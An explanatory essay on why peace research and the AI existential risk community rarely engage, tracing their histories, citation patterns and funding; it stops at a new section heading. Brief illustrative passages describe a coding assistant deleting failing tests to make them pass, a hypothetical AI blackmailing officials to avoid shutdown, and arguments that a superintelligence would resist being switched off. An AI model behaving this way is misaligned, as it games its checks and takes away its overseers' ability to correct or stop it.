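# Why Peace Research and the AI Existential Risk Community Rarely Engage

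## The two fields and the distance between them

Peace research, or peace and conflict studies, is the academic study of the causes of war and violence and the conditions for peace. Many of its best-known institutes are in Scandinavia and Germany. The AI existential risk community is a younger and looser body of researchers, organisations and donors, most of them in the United States and Britain. Their main concern is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. People in both fields work on how humanity might avoid disaster and write about arms races, treaties and rivalry between great powers, but they seldom read, fund or cite each other.

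Each name covers people who have rather little in common, though, and the distance varies a good deal with which of them one compares.

### Peace research

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who distinguished negative peace, the absence of direct violence, from positive peace, which also requires the absence of structural violence. Structural violence is avoidable harm that social arrangements cause without any identifiable attacker. The textbook case is a death from tuberculosis when a cure exists but the patient cannot get it. Korea has more or less had negative peace since the 1953 armistice, which stopped the large-scale fighting but was not followed by a peace treaty. A country that ends a civil war and then opens its land, courts and schools to the people it used to shut out is moving towards positive peace.

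How much of this a peace researcher uses depends on which part of the field they work in. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) and the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH) all have staff who study arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons or military conduct with some means of checking them. That checking, called verification, is a speciality in its own right. These institutes came to AI through weapons, above all autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) address civilian AI in their SIPRI report, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, and write that academics and policymakers discussing AI and international peace had long looked almost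 exclusively at military applications.

Quantitative conflict researchers measure and model organised violence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden compiles data on it, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) does related statistical work, among much else. A dataset of battle deaths measures only negative peace. For this wing, AI is mainly a tool. Håvard Hegre leads a forecasting system, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which in December 2025 projected that Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria would have the most battle-related deaths in 2026. PRIO lists three other projects under AI: one on the norms that come with Chinese digital infrastructure in Southeast Asia, one on the ethics of AI-enabled weapons, and one on digital authoritarianism in Asia. The weapons project would fit in with the research done in Stockholm or Hamburg, so the wings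 overlap. But none of the four projects is about people losing control of AI systems.

The peacebuilding and critical wing relies most on the concepts of positive peace and structural violence. Its members study mediation, reconciliation and how a settlement can leave an unjust order in place, and many also work in the field with armed groups and governments. One centre is the University of Innsbruck, which has a UNESCO chair for peace studies. Noah Taylor, a peace researcher there, describes a move from managing conflict (containing violence) through resolving it (treating it as a problem with a solution) to "conflict transformation", which treats conflict as a source of change that people can steer away from violence. It is not obvious how someone with this background should use a paper on training methods for language models, and few seem to have tried.

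### The AI existential risk community

An existential risk, strictly defined, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world war that killed hundreds of millions would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild, though a peace researcher would consider it about the worst failure imaginable.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A programming assistant that is told to make failing tests pass and does so by deleting them is misaligned in a small way, because it follows the literal instruction but not its purpose. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose system that takes over critical infrastructure and blackmails officials into leaving it switched on. The worry is that poor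 alignment in a very capable system could lead to loss of control, which could be permanent. Many AI researchers accept that such a system could be poorly aligned but doubt the steps that follow.

Technical alignment researchers work on the AI systems themselves. Some are at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others are at non-profits such as METR, which tests what AI models can do unaided, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces their agenda to a 2016 paper that turned philosophical worries about superintelligence into engineering problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. This work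 calls for training in computer science and hardly any knowledge of wars or treaties.

Researchers at governance institutes study what rules governments and companies should adopt for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, a leading institute, write about licensing, risk assessment and the release of powerful models. Their subject is closer to arms control than that of anyone else in the community.

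The AI existential risk community also includes campaigners. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarises its argument. Campaigners who want to halt AI development and engineers who try to make it safer from inside the companies share a fear but disagree, often bitterly, about how to respond.

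### Evidence of a gap

Good measurements exist for a neighbouring divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller use "safety" for work on highly capable systems, deception and existential risk, and "ethics" for work on present harms, bias and accountability. The comparison is useful here because they describe AI ethics as drawing on critical theory and looking for harm in social systems, which is fairly close to Galtung's idea of structural violence.

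The study began with 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of these conferences were general meetings on machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security. A search with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a check with a language model, left 6,442 relevant papers. Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords, so a pure safety paper scored 1 and a pure ethics paper scored 0. There were 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, and only 609, or 9.5 per cent of the total, fell in between.

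The two researchers built a co-authorship network from the papers, in which each point is an author and a line joins two authors who have written a paper together. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and measured homophily, the share of lines that join authors in the same camp. It was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors.

The total is higher than either camp's figure because a line between the camps counts against each camp separately but only once in the total. For every 100 such lines, the two camp figures imply about 277 lines within safety and 215 within ethics, so 492 of 592 lines, or 83.1 per cent, stay within a camp. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half of the lines would have crossed between camps, but about one in six did.

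The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the headline figure. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every line to a "mixed" author, someone whose papers matched keywords of both kinds. Mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the 4,564 regular authors, so the headline figure describes the separation between two pure camps that together include only about half of them. A single stray ethics keyword in one paper is enough to make an author "mixed", so the size of this group does not prove that many researchers bridge the two fields.

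Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and the best-connected 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent. Most of this concentration would appear without a divide, because a few prolific people connect most co-authorship networks. When the two researchers shuffled the camp labels at random over the same network, the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 per cent. Their figure for reach is better evidence of a divide. Within five steps along the network, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels. The study gives good grounds for believing that there is a real but moderate social separation among people who attend the same conferences.

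The figure has no direct bearing on peace research, because it comes from computing conferences, while peace researchers publish in peace journals and institute reports, and its keyword lists were made only for safety and ethics. A comparable figure would need a sample from both literatures. Anyone can count the references in two documents, one from each side, in an afternoon, but the result is only an illustration. A reference is also weaker evidence of contact than a co-authored paper, because it shows only that somebody knew of a work.

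The document representing peace research is the SIPRI report on civilian AI by Boulanin and colleagues. The count covers only the report's 123 numbered notes, not its boxes, and includes each work once, however often it appears. A cited work counts as coming from the AI existential risk community if one of the community's organisations or online forums issued it, or if an author named in the note works mainly on catastrophic risk from AI. Publications by companies and governments do not count, nor do news stories about people in the community.

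By this rule, the notes contain 20 such works out of roughly 140. They include the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, METR's study of how long a task AI can complete, two online posts by the physicist Max Tegmark, and four papers by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. About seven more are arguable, such as a Google DeepMind paper on testing models for extreme risks, and a lenient count would be 27. Either figure is well above the eight or so references to earlier work by SIPRI or the report's own authors. A reference is not an endorsement, and the same notes include some of the community's fiercest critics. The report is also a favourable case for finding such references, since its subject lies where the two fields overlap.

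For the existential risk community, the document is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This second International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. People from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and similar organisations helped to write it, so it is a fair place to see what that community reads. But the community did not produce it alone, since its writers also include well-known sceptics and governments nominated the members of its advisory panel.

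In the report by Bengio and colleagues, none of references 47 to 434, which mostly concern what AI can do, fake content and manipulation, was published by a peace research institute. The closest is a paper on deepfakes in finance from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which is a foreign policy think tank despite its name. This is limited evidence about the whole report, which has 1,451 references according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think-tank briefing. These 388 references end before the material on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, where any citation of an arms control institute would probably appear.

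The list of contributors is perhaps better evidence, because it does not depend on a chapter's topic. It gives the affiliations of the writers and senior advisers and names the civil society organisations that reviewed the draft. Carnegie appears in all three groups, while SIPRI, PRIF, IFSH, Uppsala and PRIO appear in none. The table of contents also has no chapter on war or the military use of AI.

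In these two documents, ideas therefore move mostly from AI safety into arms control, and even there the contact is thin in places. Boulanin and colleagues read the existential risk literature, but the six advisers they thank for the project come from robotics and responsible AI, not from existential risk organisations. Even this much engagement is new, since SIPRI's staff have followed military AI for years and by November 2025 were citing Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong in a report for diplomats. One report cannot establish a trend across the arms control wing, but it suggests that contact there is growing. PRIO's list of projects shows nothing similar, and Taylor, speaking from the peacebuilding side, was perplexed at how little attention colleagues gave to existential risk. People who study weapons and treaties have begun to engage with the subject, while those who study conflict data,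 mediation and structural violence mostly have not. Any explanation of the distance between the fields has to account for this difference, which a general dislike between them would not produce.

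## Where each field came from

Peace research had several beginnings, and people who count wars, people who track weapons and people who study injustice trace their work to different founders. Only those who track weapons had a professional reason to notice AI early, which partly explains why arms control specialists have taken an interest in it while most of their colleagues have not. The AI existential risk community formed decades later among mathematicians, philosophers and programmers, few of whom had studied war.

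### Counting wars and tracking weapons

Taylor traces peace research to international relations, a discipline that formed after the First World War and whose scholars then saw the Second begin. Pacifist churches, chiefly the Quakers and Mennonites, and the movements led by Gandhi and Martin Luther King gave peace research much of its moral outlook. Psychologists influenced the field from the 1960s.

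Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, brought statistics to the study of war. He ranked every "deadly quarrel" on record by the logarithm of its dead, so that a single murder scores 0, a war that kills a million people scores 6, and each world war scores about 7. He found that wars begin much as accidents do, at random and with no clear trend. On the same scale, the death of everyone now alive would score about 9.9. But Richardson worked out how often quarrels of each size occur by counting past cases, and none has been that large. The compilers of today's conflict datasets also depend on past cases, which is probably one reason they have done little work on a catastrophe that has never happened.

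Richardson also wrote equations for arms races. In the simplest version two similar countries have levels of armament x and y, and these change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g
dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here k is how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, a is how strongly the cost of its own weapons holds it back, and g is a standing grievance. Adding the two lines gives the change in the total, s = x + y:

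ds/dt = (k − a)s + 2g

If a is larger than k, the total settles at 2g/(a − k). If k is larger than a, the total grows faster and faster until something outside the equations stops it. Two frightened governments can cause this growth even if neither is an aggressor. Peace research has kept this idea ever since.

Richardson died in 1953, when his main works on war existed only on microfilm. In 1957 a group at the University of Michigan, including the economist Kenneth Boulding and the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, started the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and Rapoport explained Richardson's theory at length in its first volume. In 1959 Galtung, who had studied mathematics and sociology, founded PRIO in Oslo. He started the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1964.

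Sweden set up SIPRI in 1966 to mark 150 years of unbroken peace. In its yearbook, SIPRI (1987) described its field as problems of peace and conflict, "especially those of arms control and disarmament". Its staff tracked warheads and military budgets, which required physicists and engineers as well as social scientists. West Germany followed with PRIF in 1970 and IFSH in 1971. Both alliances expected the country to be a battlefield, so its researchers could hardly ignore weapons, though they disagreed about deterrence. IFSH's first director, Wolf Graf von Baudissin, was a retired general. In Frankfurt, the political scientist Dieter Senghaas attacked nuclear deterrence as "organised peacelessness", a system that kept both sides permanently ready for war.

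### Galtung's argument of 1969

The founding text of the shift towards injustice is Galtung's *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969). It starts from the ordinary idea that peace is the absence of violence, so what counts as peace depends on what counts as violence. Galtung rejects the usual definition of violence, in which one person deliberately kills or injures another, because a brutally unequal society would then count as peaceful if nobody in it attacked anyone.

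The replacement definition is much wider. Under it, violence is present when something influences people so that their actual physical and mental condition falls below their potential. "Potential" means what is possible with the knowledge and resources of the time, so only avoidable harm counts as violence. A life expectancy of thirty was not violence in the Stone Age, when nobody could have raised it, but it would be today, whether war or injustice caused it.

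Galtung then sorts violence in six ways. For instance, it can be physical or psychological, and it can work through rewards as well as punishments. The most important distinction is between personal violence, which someone commits, as when one husband beats his wife, and structural violence, which no one in particular commits, as when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance. An ethics that condemns only intended harm will miss structural violence and, as Galtung puts it, catch the small fry while the big fish escape. He also distinguishes manifest violence from latent violence, which is present when a situation is so unstable that a small challenge could set off a great deal of killing.

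Galtung attributes structural violence mainly to unequal power. People with high incomes also tend to have the best education, health care and political access. Those at the bottom often deal with each other only through those at the top, so they struggle to organise. Galtung argues that societies drift towards such arrangements unless people work persistently to prevent it.

Galtung then argues that neither kind of violence is merely a form of the other. A feudal order can shorten lives without anyone striking a blow, and revolutionaries can kill the rulers and take their posts, leaving the structure unchanged. He finds no general rule that either kind is necessary or sufficient to get rid of the other. Ending war therefore won't by itself end injustice, and ending injustice won't by itself end war, so peace must have both a negative and a positive side, with neither ranked above the other.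 In Galtung's view, researchers who study only war tend to end up accepting "law and order" societies, while those who study only injustice tend to end up excusing bloodshed.

Nearly all of this depends on the definition of violence. Someone who prefers to call an avoidable death from tuberculosis an injustice, and to keep the word "violence" for attacks, can accept every fact in the paper and still reject its conclusion about what peace researchers should study. Galtung fairly openly calls the definition of peace part of a "scientific strategy" for directing attention to the right problems. In a 1977 article of "friendly quarrels" with Galtung, Boulding complained that the strategy had worked too well, because the label "negative peace" made preventing war sound like the less important part of the field's work.

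The paper is more cautious about war than its reputation suggests. Galtung writes that latent violence in Europe could erupt into nuclear war, so European peace researchers should concentrate on personal violence. He wants research in the Americas to concentrate on structural violence, which by his estimate already took a yearly toll "of nuclear magnitudes". Three pages later, though, he describes arms control and disarmament as "perhaps of more marginal significance" than nonviolent action and more equal forms of organisation.

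Galtung's paper also followed a change of mood as much as it caused one. In 1968 Herman Schmid, of Lund University in Sweden, had attacked the field, arguing that researchers should help the weak fight their conflicts instead of calming everybody down. Galtung accepted part of the criticism. He explained in a footnote that a major war in the North Atlantic area had not come, while exploitation had continued or grown, so attention shifted at the end of the 1960s. Herman Kahn, the best-known American theorist of nuclear war, visited PRIO in May 1969, and in another footnote Galtung recorded Kahn's remark about why students and Irish policemen feel so differently about damage to property.

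Much of the peacebuilding and critical wing descends from this paper. A Copenhagen institute later added securitization theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. People trained in this tradition learn to ask who benefits from a warning of catastrophe. That habit is useful, but it can also become a reason not to examine the catastrophe itself.

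### From the intelligence explosion to existential risk

The central idea of the AI existential risk field is slightly older than SIPRI. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" and called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes the condition he attached, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

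In Good's argument, the danger comes from the machine's ability alone, without states, armies or enemies, and would exist even in a world at peace. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, built on this argument in a 1993 essay on the "singularity", the point beyond which machine-driven progress becomes impossible to follow. He listed human extinction among the possible results. Mainstream opinion was skeptical. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who took human extinction seriously, compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

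The people who did take it seriously met largely online. The Extropians mailing list was a forum for transhumanists, who hope to extend human life and abilities through technology. On 12 May 2001 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Yale, announced a paper on the list. He wrote that it came from a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology organisation, and would soon go to a transhumanist conference in Berlin (Bostrom 2001, *Existential Risks*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, another regular on the list, had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. According to Burden et al., Yudkowsky at first meant to build a safe superintelligence and only later turned to studying the dangers.

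*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) did for the AI existential risk community roughly what Galtung's paper had done for critical peace research. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Genocide, for example, is local and terminal, while a world war with conventional weapons is global but "endurable". Only risks that are both global and terminal count as existential. Bostrom then ranks the sudden ways in which intelligent life might end, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

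Both founding papers measure harm against human potential, but Galtung means what people could have now with existing knowledge, while Bostrom means everything that humanity and its descendants might ever become. A contented and perfectly just farming society that never invented anything more could satisfy Galtung, but Bostrom would class it as an existential disaster of a type called "technological arrest".

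A student who began with either paper would also learn that war, though terrible, is not the main problem. Galtung and Bostrom play it down with nearly the same image. Galtung describes war as "waves on otherwise tranquil waters", and says the still water beneath may hold more violence than the waves. Bostrom calls the world wars, along with the great plagues, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

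Bostrom refers to a "vast literature" on nuclear war and says he has "nothing to add". The paper's hundred or so references include Thomas Schelling, the American theorist of bargaining and threats, but no peace research journal or institute. In a footnote, Bostrom gives a reason for keeping the two causes apart. He writes that a million dollars could transform research on existential risk but would be a drop in the ocean if spent on world peace. This was plausible in 2002 because the field was new and hardly anyone worked in it, but it does not show that peace research was irrelevant to existential risk.

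In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. By then, according to Burden et al., the subject was moving from speculation to decision theory and Bayesian probability, which treat an AI system as an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected value. Bostrom brought a decade of such arguments together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It argues that a very intelligent machine could have any goal, and that nearly any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A machine built only to make paperclips would have reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips.

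Newcomers in this period learned to work on problems like one posed by Nate Soares and colleagues, who asked how much a designer should make a machine value letting people press its off switch. If the value is too low, the machine resists. If it is too high, the machine provokes people into pressing the switch. If the designer balances the two exactly, the machine has a reason to gamble, because it loses nothing by being shut down if the gamble fails. The problem is real, and a logician can work on it for years without help from diplomats or historians of arms control.

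Effective altruism supplied the AI risk community with recruits and, later, most of its donors. The movement took shape in Oxford around 2010, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill urged people to compare charities by how much good each pound did. It first focused on global poverty. Once its members counted future generations, a small reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh almost anything else. Galtung had considered a similar calculation in 1969 and wanted peace institutes to estimate the lives lost to each kind of violence, but refused to make such sums the basis for political action. Galtung argued that a rule of reducing total violence would justify any small improvement and discourage the search for a much better one. Effective altruists would answer that they are looking for the best option. It is harder for them to answer Galtung's other objection, that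 the sums may leave out how some kinds of violence lead to more violence later.

Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, where the Centre for the Governance of AI also began. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024 after a long dispute between it and the philosophy faculty.

### Where the two histories touched

Both fields could claim the Russell-Einstein Manifesto as an ancestor. Bertrand Russell released it in July 1955, and Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and it urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. At the time, the fear of extinction and the wish to abolish war were part of the same argument. The manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately in Pugwash, Canada, to discuss nuclear weapons.

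The circle around Pugwash, which still exists, overlapped with the arms control wing of peace research. SIPRI's governing board in 1987 included the physicist Francesco Calogero, who became secretary-general of Pugwash two years later, and Egon Bahr, who then ran IFSH. Pugwash had no comparable overlap with the mailing lists where the AI existential risk community was about to form.

Rapoport is the early peace researcher whose work bears most directly on the methods of the AI existential risk community. He was a game theorist, so it was hard to dismiss him as a pacifist who disliked mathematics. *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) accused the American nuclear strategists of claiming more than their mathematics could support. To assess a nuclear threat, a strategist multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value. The probability that a coin will land heads has a clear meaning because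 anyone can toss it a thousand times, but nobody can rerun a nuclear crisis, so Rapoport considered any figure for the chance of war only a guess. He thought the values were no better, because someone first had to decide what a destroyed city was worth, and the arithmetic hid that moral judgement.

Rapoport also thought the strategists had drawn the wrong lesson from game theory. Game theory's recommendations are firmest for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The nuclear stand-off was closer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had armed. Neither side can avoid this outcome by calculating only its own advantage. Rapoport concluded that the players needed trust and conscience, which the strategists left out of their models.

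Kahn had already given the strategists' answer in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He argued that the weapons exist, somebody has to decide what to do about them, and refusing to estimate the risks is also a decision. Bostrom agrees with Kahn. In his 2002 paper, he says that people must act on their best subjective estimate, puts the chance of an existential disaster at no less than 25 per cent, and adds that even 1 per cent would justify serious work. Rapoport's objection has less force against Bostrom than it had against the strategists, because Bostrom mostly uses his estimate to argue for more research, and if it is wrong, some of that research is wasted. The strategists used their estimates to decide how hard to push a nuclear opponent.

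Rapoport left Michigan for Toronto in 1970, and Michigan closed its conflict research centre the following year. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* survived and is now a leading outlet for quantitative work on war. No institute that later dealt with AI developed Rapoport's critique of expected-value reasoning into a research programme.

SIPRI took up AI early. The physicist Allan Din wrote a chapter on "strategic computing" for one of its volumes in 1986 and then edited a book, *Arms and artificial intelligence* (Din, 1987). The work was prompted by the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which would have relied on computers to make decisions faster than people could. SIPRI called the book the first broad overview of machine intelligence in international security. Its fourteen contributors came from six countries and included three Soviet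 researchers, who wrote on AI and disarmament. Others covered the automated battlefield, the software problems of missile defence, and how computers might help inspectors catch cheating. Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour applied game theory to verification, and Din described ARMCO-1, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from specialists) for nuclear arms control.

Judging by their titles, the chapters cover AI as a part of weapons and as a tool for limiting them. None of the titles suggests a machine that escapes human control, although Good had published the argument 22 years earlier. The omission was reasonable in 1987, when a program like ARMCO-1 could do nothing outside its narrow subject. The book seems to have had no direct successor. SIPRI returned to the subject in *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2020), by which time both the technology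 and the researchers had changed.

The closest contact between the two fields came from someone outside both. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, presented *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper warning about arms races, at a Foresight Institute conference. It contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence", the term AI companies now use for their goal. Gubrud defined it as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can replace people in nearly any industrial or military task.

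Gubrud's main worry was factories that could copy themselves. If each generation took fifteen minutes, as the paper suggests it might, a country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind and face sixteen times as many weapons as it had. Every government would feel pressure to start building first and, once the weapons were in place, to shoot first. Gubrud thought that advanced AI could produce the same danger without nanotechnology. People had limited the Cold War arms race because they got tired, made mistakes and sometimes refused to fight, and a fully automated war machine would have none of these limits. In Richardson's equations, automation would shrink the fatigue coefficient, a, and leave the reaction coefficient, k, unchanged.

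Gubrud had read Vinge and took seriously the idea that machines might escape human control, but was even more frightened by "a technology committed to warfare and divided against itself". Gubrud's remedies came from arms control: a ban on weapons in space, nuclear disarmament, intrusive inspections and, eventually, an "integrated international security system".

Bostrom cited Gubrud's paper five years later for its analysis of arms races. The same phrase, an "integrated international security system", appears near the end of Bostrom's own recommendations, so some arms control thinking did enter the founding text of existential risk. Bostrom left others to work out how to build such a system. Bostrom's paper gives more detail about a different remedy, which is to be ready, as a last resort, to attack a country that insists on developing a lethal technology without adequate controls, even if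 that country has not begun any open violence. Bostrom hopes that nobody will ever have to do this. But Gubrud feared the pressure to strike first, and Rapoport's objection to guessed probabilities applies again here, because a wrong guess would start a war.

Gubrud later campaigned against autonomous weapons. *Stopping killer robots* (Gubrud, 2014) argued that major powers would not seriously consider a ban without substantial pressure from civil society. According to Human Rights Watch (2015), roboticists, ethicists and others had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and in 2013 it enlisted more than 270 experts to support a call for a ban. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist and peace researcher, co-founded the committee and wrote a paper for it with Gubrud on how to verify compliance with a ban. The committee focused on weapons that choose their own targets.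 Peace researchers seem to have founded no similar organisation to address the larger danger in Gubrud's 1997 paper, a race between states to build general AI.

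## Who pays for each field

A peace institute would have needed funding to study the race Gubrud described. Governments pay for most European peace research, and they mostly want help with conflicts already under way. A few very rich people pay for most research on existential risk from AI, and they want results before the danger arrives, which they think may be only years away. None of these funders stops researchers from reading the other field's work, but researchers are usually paid to work on a particular subject.

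### Public money for peace research

SIPRI had an operating income of SEK 112.6 million in 2025, or roughly $12 million. A quarter was a core grant from the Swedish parliament, and 70 per cent came from external projects. The core grant has stayed at SEK 28.402 million since at least 2023. In 2025 it would have covered about 38 per cent of the wage bill, so most salaries depended on external projects.

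The amounts on SIPRI's 2023 donor list add up to about SEK 110 million. The Swedish foreign ministry gave 47 per cent of that. The EU came next with SEK 9.3 million, followed by the Dutch, British, German and Swiss foreign ministries with SEK 4 to 6 million each. Four private foundations (Robert Bosch, Open Society, Ploughshares and Richard Lounsbery) together gave about 4 per cent. Some of these grants cover several years, so the shares are approximate.

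Even a supportive government can cut its funding quickly. Besides the core grant, Sweden gave SIPRI a "strategic grant", which fell from SEK 32.5 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2023 and 15 million in 2024, according to SIPRI's annual report, *Årsredovisning för Stiftelsen Stockholms Internationella Fredsforskningsinstitut* (2025). Openaid, the Swedish government's aid database, lists a payment of the same size as foreign aid under *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) 2024*. SIPRI ran a deficit of SEK 6 million in 2024 and set up a department to look for grants. In 2025 its project income rose by SEK 7 million and it made a small surplus.

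In May 2025, the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs (2025) announced another SEK 14 million for that year in *Government to increase support to peace and security research*. The money was for research on disinformation during conflict, migration and forced displacement, and climate and security, especially in regions "of particular interest to Sweden". A SIPRI researcher could hardly have justified studying loss of control over AI under any of these subjects. The announcement quoted Benjamin Dousa, the minister responsible for development aid and foreign trade. Aid money probably also helps explain why peacebuilding researchers have been slower than arms control specialists to take up AI, since a donor that has to justify its spending in terms of poverty and displacement has little reason to fund work on superintelligence.

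PRIO relies more on research councils, above all the Research Council of Norway and the European Research Council (ERC). An ERC grant can last five years, and ERC money helped Hegre build VIEWS. The councils use peer review and let applicants largely choose their subject, so a PRIO researcher could propose a project on existential risk from AI without persuading a diplomat that it served foreign policy. But the reviewers would probably include specialists in past wars, who might reasonably ask where the data would come from.

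German institutes mix the two kinds of funding. IFSH, which has more than 70 staff, gets its income from the city-state of Hamburg and from outside grants, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. Some of the grants come from the German foreign ministry and some from bodies that use scientific review. The federal research ministry paid for a study of how Germany tries to prevent Islamist extremism, which lasted more than four years. The German Foundation for Peace Research, which the federal government created in 2000, pays for workshops in which Russians, Ukrainians and Germans work out ideas of peace. From 2026 the German Research Foundation is paying for eight linked projects on "the promise of security in catastrophic times", about how European democracies set priorities for protection when several crises come at once. So German funders will pay for research on catastrophe,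 at least when it concerns what governments owe their citizens.

In autumn 2025, Hamburg's parliament voted to back IFSH's application to join the Leibniz Association. The federal government and the states share the core costs of Leibniz institutes, which already include PRIF. Membership would give IFSH a steadier income, and therefore more freedom to study topics that no ministry has asked about.

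### One project from Brussels to Stockholm

SIPRI's 2025 report on civilian AI came out of a project that the EU funded as part of its foreign policy. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, sent the member states a plan for the project, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), on 26 October 2022. The member states adopted it on 18 November under a treaty article that normally requires unanimity. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) gave €1,782,285.71 over 36 months, or about €594,000 a year, to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which ran the project with SIPRI's support. SIPRI's donor list for 2023 shows SEK 2.9 million from that office, which may be SIPRI's share of the EU money for the first year.

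In its decision on AI, the Council justified the spending partly by citing an EU strategy on illicit firearms, which had called for research into how to keep small arms secure. Officials often have to fit a new subject under an existing policy, so the link between the two can look odd.

For its money, the EU asked for:

- a handbook, about ten podcasts and nine or ten blog posts
- four regional workshops for students and teachers, each pairing a university in the EU with one elsewhere, and one international workshop
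- up to nine online dialogues among experts and up to six roundtables with companies
- one public report

Students and teachers would fill in surveys before and after the workshops. The UN office and SIPRI had to report on progress every three months, and the UN office had to publicize the EU's contribution. Over three years, the project required twelve progress reports and one research report. Most of the work was teaching and bringing people together, which SIPRI does well, but it leaves less time to develop a new argument.

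The terms also limited which dangers the project would address. Its objective was to reduce the risk that "irresponsible actors" would divert or misuse civilian AI. The plan's first example was fake video made with generative adversarial networks, an image-making technique from 2014. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days after the Council's decision. The objective did not cover AI that nobody could control, unless someone was misusing it, or harm done by responsible governments, such as those funding the project. The member states also ruled out any new standards, principles or regulation, because they reserved these matters for themselves.

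Boulanin and colleagues followed the programme almost exactly, holding seven expert dialogues, two public panels, six company roundtables and five student workshops, and they added four roundtables with professors. Yet they also covered accidents and loss of control in their report, and concluded that governments will have to intervene because self-governance by AI companies and researchers is not enough. They note that the views are their own and not the EU's. The case counts against the idea that a funder's terms dictate the findings, since the terms had much more influence on how the researchers spent their three years than on what they concluded.

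In October 2025 the UN office asked for three more months but no more money, mainly because people from the Global South were struggling to get visas. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) granted the request 55 days later.

A grant of 39 months is fairly long, and complaints about short project cycles can be overdone. But SIPRI now has staff who know the literature on frontier AI, and whether they can keep working on it after the grant ends depends on another outside funding decision. The extra money from the Swedish government comes a year at a time. SIPRI writes in its accounts for 2025 that "stable and long-term funding is crucial" to its independence. Work on a danger with no fixed date is especially hard to fund this way, because a ministry can always put it off until next year.

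### Private fortunes and AI risk

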